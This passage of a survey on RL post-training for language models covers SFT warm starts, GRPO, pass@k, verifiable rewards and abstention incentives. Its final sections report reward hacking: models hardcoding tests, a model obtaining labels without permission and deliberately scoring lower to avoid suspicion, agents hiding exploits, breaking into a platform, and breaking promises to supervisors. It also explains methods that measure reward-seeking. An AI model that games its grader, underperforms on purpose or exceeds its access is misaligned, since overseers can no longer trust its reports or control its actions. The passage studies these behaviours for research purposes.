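Training expands the support when it brings new pairs above the threshold. It reshapes the policy when it moves probability among pairs that stay above the threshold. It can also push pairs below the threshold, which Zhao and colleagues call attrition.

The model from the last section took a wrong turn in 30% of rollouts and recovered from 10% of those, so 3% of its rollouts contained a recovery. Suppose the threshold is 1% of rollouts. If the model had recovered from only one wrong turn in 1,000, just 0.03% of its rollouts would contain a recovery, far below the threshold. A warm start that taught it to recover 10% of the time would then expand its support, and RL that raised recovery from 10% to 60% would be reshaping. But if RL cut wrong turns to 5% of rollouts and left the recovery rate at 10%, recoveries would drop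 to 0.5% of rollouts and leave the effective support, even though the model would still be as good at recovering.

Neither training stage is tied to one of these effects. SFT on answers that the model could already write mostly reshapes its output distribution, and Zhao and colleagues allow that RL can expand the support with strong exploration or feedback on intermediate steps. No single value of $\epsilon$ is correct, and for RL a sensible value depends on how many rollouts the developer can run.

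### Why reinforcement learning needs some early success

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones with probability $1-(1-p)^8-p^8$.

| Success rate | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
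| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Larger groups make a right answer more likely only because the model writes more answers in total, which takes more compute. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one right answer is 6.2% whether the model writes one group of 64 or eight groups of eight.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games for which they could calculate the right action exactly, then ran RL. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of answers in which the right action won, and about 35 such groups gave a run even odds of learning it. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs to write about 490 answers to produce 35 such groups, and one that succeeds 0.1%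 of the time needs about 35,000. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and changing the learning rate or optimizer moved the threshold, so the figure of 35 probably doesn't apply to large models.

A better algorithm doesn't remove the need for a starting model that sometimes succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Two of them estimated the value of each step, which should help a model learn more from each success, but there were no successes to learn from. All four ended at zero, even though the step-level methods trained for about five times as long. When the starting model succeeded on about 20% of attempts, every algorithm tested learned the task. *What Broke & Why* warns developers that a run with no reward looks the same as one that is slow to start.

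A different reward can help when success is very rare. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, had the model write its reasoning and then computed the probability it gave to a reference answer. Used directly as the reward, this probability equals the right-or-wrong score on average, so it also gives almost no signal when success is very rare. If the reasoning raises the probability from one in a million to two in a million, the reward rises by only a millionth. The logarithm of the probability rises by 0.69, as it does for any doubling. On maths problems, log-probability rewards did as well as right-or-wrong scores or better. On long answers that no program could check, they only matched SFT, and the model's written reasoning shrank until the training was close to SFT. The log-probability gives a signal even when the model never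 succeeds, but it requires a supplied answer, as supervised training does.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) bases a general theory on coverage, the probability that a model places on high-quality responses. It shows that coverage is necessary and sufficient for success, both in post-training and in sampling many answers and picking the best. It also shows that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage improves with data faster than the prediction loss does, without the same dependence on text length. Since SFT uses the same loss, these results are a reason to expect SFT to prepare a model for RL even where it leaves errors uncorrected.

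### The two-stage recipe with the bugs removed

To give RL early successes, mixed-policy methods supply expert answers during RL rather than beforehand, training on them and the model's own rollouts in a single stage. Several groups developed such methods and reported better results than SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in the software behind the SFT baselines.

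The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many processors. A batch of examples is often too big to process at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model. When developers moved the optimizer (the part that applies the update) to the main processor to save graphics memory, DeepSpeed passed on only the first micro-batch's gradient and gave no warning. The bug dates from September 2024 and affected three popular training tools, TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory.

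The second bug affected how OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory averaged the loss. SFT should average over all the answer tokens in a batch, but the faulty code averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug present or fixed, and averaged its scores on five maths benchmarks and one of general knowledge:

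| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate implementation in another library | 53.8 |

The mixed methods ran in a library that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the baselines. The baseline for one method, SRFT, was weak for another reason. SRFT's developers fine-tuned it with a learning rate ten times lower than the others used, which lowered its score by 5.5 points.

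The researchers then ran both stages with working software. They fine-tuned each model on about 46,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it for 500 steps with GRPO on the same problems. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT followed by RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
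| Best of five mixed methods | 53.2 | 21.5 |

On Llama, SFT alone beat every mixed method by more than 12 points. Llama had seen little mathematical reasoning in pretraining, so it gained most from a warm start. After SFT, it began RL earning about 60% of the possible reward on the training problems. The two mixed methods that the researchers reran started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. On Qwen, which had seen more maths in pretraining, the mixed methods came much closer. Even so, a shortened recipe with 50 steps of RL reached 55.6 on Qwen and used about 55% as much computation as LUFFY, one of the mixed methods.

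These results support doing SFT first, but they don't establish why RL then helps. RL added 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama, but no run used the same extra computation for more SFT. Qwen's average answer shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 during RL. The tests cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain may come from more answers finishing within the limit.

The comparison with mixed methods is also limited. Three of the five Llama scores come from the methods' own papers, which used a different prompt format. On benchmarks outside maths, SRFT's reported average was 62.5, compared with 59.9 for SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues also point out that a mixed method might do better if it started from a properly fine-tuned model, which nobody had tried.

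### When the warm start can be skipped

DeepSeek-R1-Zero managed without a warm start. DeepSeek reported that its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Pretraining had already given the model a usable start, which explains much of this success. If every problem were equally hard, a model with 15.6% accuracy would produce both correct and incorrect answers in about three out of four groups of eight.

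DeepSeek added a supervised stage for R1 that used thousands of long worked examples. This was partly to make the model's working easier to read, since a reward for the final answer does not penalise hard-to-read working. R1's success therefore doesn't imply that RL would have failed without the supervised stage.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how little pretraining is enough. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them maths, and ran RL on checkpoints saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and RL raised this to about 18% in the runs that improved. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints never improved, as one would expect if a run must happen upon enough successes early on. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone matched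 SFT followed by RL.

On harder competition problems, RL alone did worse than SFT, but adding 10 billion tokens of maths-heavy text to the pretraining brought the two level. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from it. Sampling more rollouts did not change the final result. For the smaller model, relevant pretraining data mattered more than size or extra sampling.

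An agent has to produce valid actions as well as correct answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on four kinds of task. On maths and instruction following, RL straight from the pretrained model worked well. It raised accuracy on AIME 2026 from 6.5% to 25.8% and the score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, from 46.0% to 86.2%. Search was different because the model had to call a search engine in an exact format and use the results. RL without SFT lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs, and more and more answers hit the length limit. When they fine-tuned the model on filtered examples of successful searches and then ran RL, accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 13.3% to 49.9%.

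The 13.3% score shows that the pretrained model already got some of these questions right, perhaps from memory. A nonzero score therefore doesn't guarantee that RL can start. The model must sometimes succeed through the behaviour the developer wants to reinforce, which here meant making a valid search and using the results.

Jiang and colleagues similarly advise in their survey that SFT is essential when the task is new to the model or the model rarely produces a good answer. A developer can skip it if the pretrained model already earns rewards in the right format and it doesn't matter much how the answers read. In practice, these conditions mostly hold for maths and other tasks with a simple output, on models whose pretraining included plenty of similar material.

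### Too much supervised training, or too narrow

SFT can also leave a model worse prepared for RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) read the DeepSeek-R1 report as calling an initial supervised stage necessary. They contrast it with the Llama 4 report, according to which too much SFT can constrain later RL. In many companies, separate teams run the two stages, and the SFT team hands over whichever model scores best. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters to test whether that model is the right one to start RL from.

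A standard score counts how often one attempt is right, and two very different models can have the same one. Suppose the first model solves every problem 10% of the time, while the second always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others. Both score 10%. If each gets 64 attempts per problem, the first solves 99.9% of problems at least once and the second still solves 10%. RL has something to learn from on every problem with the first model and on none with the second. The usual measure of this difference is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

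$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

Kang and colleagues found that some ways of raising the score after SFT did not improve the score after RL, or lowered it. Training for eight passes over the same examples gave better SFT scores than two passes but worse scores after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly, because these were close to what the model would have written anyway, but after RL the model scored well below models trained on other solutions. SFT greatly improved Qwen3-4B's score before RL, but its final score was lower than when RL was applied directly to the pretrained model. Some repetition still helped, since two passes over half the examples usually gave better scores than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

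They then tested which measurements could identify the best starting model before RL. Across models that differed in the amount of SFT, the ordinary score had a rank correlation with the final result of 0.75 for Llama 3 8B and 0.78 for Mistral NeMo 12B, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The correlations for Pass@64 were 0.95 and 0.92. Its lead was larger across models trained on different sets of SFT examples, with 0.94 and 0.98 against 0.69 and 0.70. Loss on held-out examples was also a good indicator of overtraining, because it rose as the model began to memorise its data, even while its test scores were still improving.

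Pass@$k$ doesn't always predict how well a model will do after RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared loss functions for the supervised stage. The one that gave Qwen3-1.7B its best scores before RL gave the worst after it, which agrees with Kang and colleagues. But pass@$k$ at large $k$ did not always rank the methods correctly either, so a model that produces good answers when sampled many times can still be hard to train with RL.

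*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports RL runs that started from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of SFT. RL failed after one pass, when the model called tools often but not yet effectively, and worked after eight. It failed again after 16, although that model had a higher single-attempt score than the eight-pass model. After 16 passes, the gap between the token probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the generation software was about five times as large as after eight. The model had also become more likely to write extremely improbable tokens after reading a tool's output. Lack of variety was apparently not the only problem, and the developers chose their starting point by both pass@$k$ and rollout length.

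More varied examples can reduce the risk. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) selects solutions that reach the answer by different routes, using only their text. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on an average of 23 solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone had a higher pass@32 than either RL alone or SFT followed by RL. RL after this SFT still gave the best single-attempt score.

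### Whether RL adds ability or makes it reliable

Pass@$k$ is also central to a dispute over what RL does to a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. A 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts on Minerva, a maths benchmark. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

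RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16% and its average pass@256 is nearly 100%. If RL raises the first success rate to 90% and the second falls to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 drops to 50%. The second rate can fall because groups of eight attempts rarely contain a success on that problem, so training rarely reinforces correct solutions to it, while updates for other problems change the same weights.

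Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the starting model sets the limit. To rule out lucky guesses, they checked by hand the starting model's answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. The starting model also gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its starting model at every number of attempts. In the terms used above, that supervised training expanded the support, whereas RL reshaped the policy and caused some attrition.

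One reply is that overall scores hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but as training went on, the model also stopped solving other problems, which increasingly offset this gain. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above that of the starting model.

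The first of these results needs careful interpretation, because a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without further training. Retesting the unchanged model would therefore make some problems look "newly solvable". The rise in overall pass@256 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting problems the model failed earlier.

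*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a larger change, on programming tasks that the starting model never solved. Rewarding only programs that passed every test taught the model nothing, so the researchers began by rewarding the share of tests passed. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but by then the model had some complete successes to learn from. The researchers then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, and pass@$k$ eventually rose by nearly 100 points. It is hard to call this mere sharpening, but it is consistent with the fifth premise, because the starting model could already write programs that passed some of the tests, and the partial reward could lead from those to complete solutions.

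Bansal and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@$k$ at large $k$ to the supervised stage. In their experiments, RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, while RL on the pretrained model raised both. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so the model had little left to discover during RL. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their maths experiments, and pass@$k$ still fell at large $k$.

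The number of attempts may explain some of the difference. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@32 of 28% and a pass@256 of 92%. If RL raises its success rate to 10%, pass@32 rises to 97%, but pass@256 has little room to improve. The same change therefore looks like new ability at 32 attempts and better reliability at 256. Whether a change expands effective support similarly depends on the chosen threshold. A rise from 0.5% to 50% counts as expansion if the threshold is 1%, but as reshaping if it is 0.1%.

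Papers from November 2026 still differ in emphasis. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which outputs a model produces without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tries to reconcile the earlier findings and finds that RL leaves the model's internal features largely as they were, so easy problems improve much more than hard ones. Training can make some hard problems solvable, but the model then forgets how to solve some easy ones. Pass@$k$ can rise on kinds of problem outside the training data, where the model forgets little, but the losses hide the gains on kinds it has trained on heavily.

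As of late 2026, the claim that RL can never take a model beyond its starting ability looks too strong, but Yue and colleagues' description of what ordinary RL runs mostly do has held up fairly well. Going beyond the starting ability seems to require additions to ordinary RL, such as partial rewards or a focus on hard problems. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and longer or larger runs may behave differently.

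The argument for the second stage doesn't depend on RL creating new abilities. By Yue and colleagues' standard, a model that learns to recover from 90% of its errors instead of 10% has only become more reliable, but it has still corrected a learner-state failure. The more serious threat to the argument is that RL could eliminate rare recoveries, as it can with rarely solved problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that RL can make a model lose problems it previously solved only rarely, even as its average score improves. A method designed to protect those problems gained most of its advantage by not losing them, but comparing final scores would have revealed very little of that benefit.

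## Rewards from answers that can be checked

The argument's sixth premise is that the reward tells good behaviour from bad in the states the model reaches. The most direct way to arrange this is to train on tasks where a program can decide whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), that program takes the place of the reward model that InstructGPT's developers trained on human rankings:

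$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the check accepts } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rest of the training, including GRPO's comparison of answers within a group, stays the same. Developers mostly use four kinds of check.

| Check | How it works | What it can wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one | A right answer that follows from wrong working |
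| Unit tests | A program runs the model's code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones | Code that fails on inputs nobody tested |
| Proof checker | Software such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows | A valid proof of a statement that doesn't express the intended problem |
| Format check | A program looks for required tags, a valid tool call or a word limit | A well-formed answer that is wrong |

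One check covers every answer the model might write, including answers that no annotator foresaw. In the arithmetic example, a person writing demonstrations would have to guess that the model sometimes produces 48 and then write a correction. The exact-match check only compares the model's answer with 47, however the model reached it.

Checks also make mistakes. A program that expects "1/2" may reject "0.5", for example. Suppose a check accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $g$ of right ones, at random. A model that is right with probability $p$ then earns an average reward of

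$$f + p\,(1 - f - g).$$

With $f$ at 5% and $g$ at 10%, improving $p$ raises the reward 85% as much as it would under a perfect check. Random mistakes therefore weaken the signal without reversing it. Predictable mistakes do more harm, because training can teach the model to produce wrong answers that the check accepts.

### From Tülu 3 to a million environments

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* used a reward computed by a program in 2015. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) and added it as a new final stage of training. The developers first fine-tuned a model on example answers, then trained it on preferences between its own answers and those of other models, and then ran RL on maths problems with known answers and on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Within months, DeepSeek-R1 had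 made RLVR the central stage of training.

RL runs have since grown much larger. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes current practice as RL for agents across about a million environments. An environment is a task together with the software the agent acts in and the check that scores the result. The biggest runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks. Lambert says that, on balance, RL now takes more computation than pretraining, much of it to generate rollouts. Beam's developers, for instance, pretrained on 6,144 processors for under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 of the same kind for four weeks, generating more than 100 million rollouts. RL therefore used at least 1.7 times as much processor time as pretraining.

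Each environment needs its own check, and a million environments need more checks than any team can read. The sixth premise therefore depends on checks that developers have mostly produced in bulk. If even a small share of them are flawed, thousands of tasks will reward the wrong behaviour.

### What the check leaves out

An exact-match check tests only the final answer. "6 × 7 = 48, and 48 + 5 = 47" therefore receives full reward, and GRPO then raises the probability of every token in it, including the 48. How often this happens depends on how easily unsound working produces the right answer. Suppose 40% of rollouts reason soundly to the right answer and the rest amount to a guess. On a question with four options, a quarter of the guesses succeed, so 27% of the rewarded rollouts contain unsound working. If the answer is an open-ended number that a guess hits 1% of the time, only 1.5% do.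 Sound reasoning still receives a higher average reward in both cases, so training favours it, but in the multiple-choice case training also reinforces a good deal of unsound working.

In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, reported how leading reasoning models did on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad when people graded their full proofs. All but one model scored under 5%, and the best scored about 25%, although these models did very well in competitions that ask only for a number. One remedy was to base the reward on the whole proof. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released that November, DeepSeek trained a second model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

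The check also ignores the language a model uses in its reasoning. If a model wrote "wolf" wherever it meant "therefore" and still ended at 47, its reward would be the same, whereas SFT would penalise every "wolf" because the examples don't contain it. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves more generally that RLVR permits unlimited drift away from ordinary language in a model's reasoning, and that SFT does not. In the accompanying experiments, drift appeared when models trained on new kinds of reasoning task, where the starting model could not already produce the target behaviour. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can expect. This matters to anyone who hopes to supervise models by reading their reasoning, though the proof doesn't establish that the reduction in reward is large.

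### Scoring the steps

A natural response is to score each step of the working. Developers usually do this with a process reward model, a network trained to predict whether a step is right. They then have to convert the scores into credit for particular tokens, and how they combine the scores matters a great deal. Suppose the model wrongly writes 48, corrects itself and finishes, and the process reward model gives the wrong step 0.1 and the others 0.9.

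| Step | Score | Credit from the final answer | Sum of scores from here on | Lowest score from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 = 48 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| No, 6 × 7 = 42 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 42 + 5 = 47 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the scores is standard in reinforcement learning, but here it gives the mistake the most credit because more steps follow it. A model can also raise the sum by adding steps that look good and achieve nothing. Taking the lowest score instead removes both problems. It penalizes the 48 and still rewards the correction, as the argument for the second stage requires, but it would also penalize any correct step before the 48.

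*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared these choices on three base models, using only mathematics problems. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed almost at once. When it was the lowest step score, models matched those trained on final answers in about 30% of the training steps. The best model, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also had checked final answers for 10% of its data, and it averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks. Step scores therefore sped up training, but the policy could exploit the process reward model that produced them, and checking a small share of final answers helped to limit this.

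### When guessing pays

Consider a factual question to which the model has an answer that is right with probability $p$. If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, answering earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing pays at any confidence above zero. If wrong answers score −1 and abstaining scores 0, answering earns

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 50%. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, the break-even confidence is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a penalty of 3 makes abstention the better choice below 75%.

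SFT has its own version of this problem. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then varied the share of unknown facts in its fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its errors on facts it had known before rose roughly linearly with the number of unknown facts it learned. Stopping training early prevented most of this increase. One interpretation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to state things it has no grounds for, like the obscure chemist's date of birth.

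RL can adapt to what a particular model knows because it scores the model's own answers. But scoring them only 1 or 0 wastes that advantage. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested the effect using maths problems altered so that they couldn't be solved from the information given. Standard RL on solvable problems cut the rate at which models declined to answer, by 80% or more in some cases. Making 10% of the training problems unsolvable restored much of the models' tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

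In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on factual questions with separate scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four benchmarks compared with RL that scores answers only as right or wrong. To see the effect on a single group of eight answers, suppose two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know".

| Answer | Advantage if wrong answers score 0 | Advantage if wrong answers score −1 |
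|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.60 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.44 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.73 |

With the penalty, training encourages abstention instead of discouraging it, but only because one of the eight answers was an abstention. If all eight had been attempts, scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would have changed nothing, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group and the rescaled scores would have been identical. Abstaining must therefore already be within the model's effective support, and a few supervised examples may be the easiest way to put it there.

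In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) avoid the fixed threshold by having the model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer. The reward is $c - (q-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns most by reporting $q = p$, its actual probability of being right, which gives it $p^2$ on average. It therefore still gains by answering, and when it is guessing, it earns more by reporting low confidence. They found that ordinary RL made models' confidence less accurate, while their reward made it more accurate with no loss of correct answers.

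The incentive to guess also arises outside factual questions. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to interrogate other models and find behaviours the researchers had hidden in those models' instructions. When they first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they switched to a binary reward tied to the planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and some targets had nothing to find. Including these targets was necessary to keep false alarms down, and in the best configuration they made up the calibration half of the training. That auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and slightly outperformed the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality,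 72.7 to 68.0.

### Reward hacking

Both of the auditor's tricks are reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes it as routine in current models, which hardcode expected test outputs, train on test data and play down problems in their own work.

RL can teach a model to cheat where supervised training on good examples would not. SFT uses a fixed set of answers, and if none of them involves cheating, the loss never rewards it. In RL, the model generates answers nobody wrote, and training reinforces those that pass the check. This allows RL to reward a correction nobody foresaw, but it can also reward answers that pass the check without doing what the developers intended.

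Hard problems make reward hacking worse. Suppose a model can't solve a programming task, but one rollout in eight passes the tests by special-casing them. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure −0.38. On an easy task where seven honest attempts and the hack all pass, every advantage is zero. Training therefore reinforces the hack most strongly when the model has no honest solution, so a developer who picks hard problems to extend a model's abilities also picks the ones where hacks are reinforced most.

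The hacks can be elaborate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In a test by the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct labels without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

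In that last case, the check was flawed, but the model was also reasoning about whoever would look at its score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts on that. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, though it has no concept of reward. A language model is seeking reward if it considers hardcoding the tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and writes honest code instead. This isn't reward hacking, but the model might hardcode the tests if it thought nobody was checking.

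### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so watching them in training can't tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account of the same study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader:

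1. Choose a harmless feature of code with two alternatives, such as building a list with a compact "comprehension" or with an explicit loop.
2. Generate thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one alternative and some other party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
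4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the feature.

If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other party and $f$ the feature, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that writes comprehensions 80% of the time when the grader likes them, and 30% of the time when users do, has a gap of 50 points. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. The method needs an opposing party because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that everybody else shared it, and the method could not identify whom a model was trying to please. Stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 recognised it and wrote in the users' style.

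The researchers validated the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the model had been trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which agreed with Redwood's view that this model had learned to hack less deeply.

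They then applied the method to checkpoints from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over three coding features and 14 evaluations, trended upwards during the run, while gaps between other parties stayed comparatively flat. This makes a general change in how the model treats authority an unlikely explanation. The flat gaps are weaker evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at recalling and using the documents, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would have a gap near zero between them however well it remembered what each wanted.

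In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. This time the documents put task completion in conflict with honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate was 87% when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, close to its rate before it was given any documents. A second evaluation, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

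Other evidence suggests that models form some internal representation of their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit, increasingly so as training went on. Anthropic also found that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke blames reward-seeking for this too, though training had presumably never rewarded that act. METR investigated in August and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. This fits Meinke's reading, but one incident can't establish which stage of training produced the motive.

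*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the same effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. Still, it is the more open of the two tests because anyone can rerun it, and its result is evidence that RLVR does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

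### Why the variety of tasks may matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and describes tests of it on several RL pipelines. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make traits like these more or less common during RL. The variety of the training tasks may be one such pressure. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

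A rough calculation with the state formula for RL shows why one would expect this. Suppose a model can get full marks in each environment in two ways: by a trick that works only there, which it tries in a share $a$ of rollouts, or by working out what the grader checks, which it does in a share $b$. The two earn the same reward, so each rollout pushes them up in proportion to $a$ and $b$. Now divide a fixed number of rollouts among $N$ environments. Each trick gets only $1/N$ of the practice, while the general strategy gets practice everywhere. At the start of training, the general strategy gains faster if

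$$b > \frac{a}{N}, \qquad \text{that is, if } N > \frac{a}{b}.$$

If the model tries the local trick 10% of the time and reasons about the grader 0.1% of the time, reasoning about the grader, which is the general strategy, gains faster than the trick when there are more than 100 environments. If the general strategy is ten times rarer, the requirement rises to 1,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking also becomes dominant with enough variety in training, however rare it is at the start. The variety needed, plotted against the initial rate of reward-seeking, is close to a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales.

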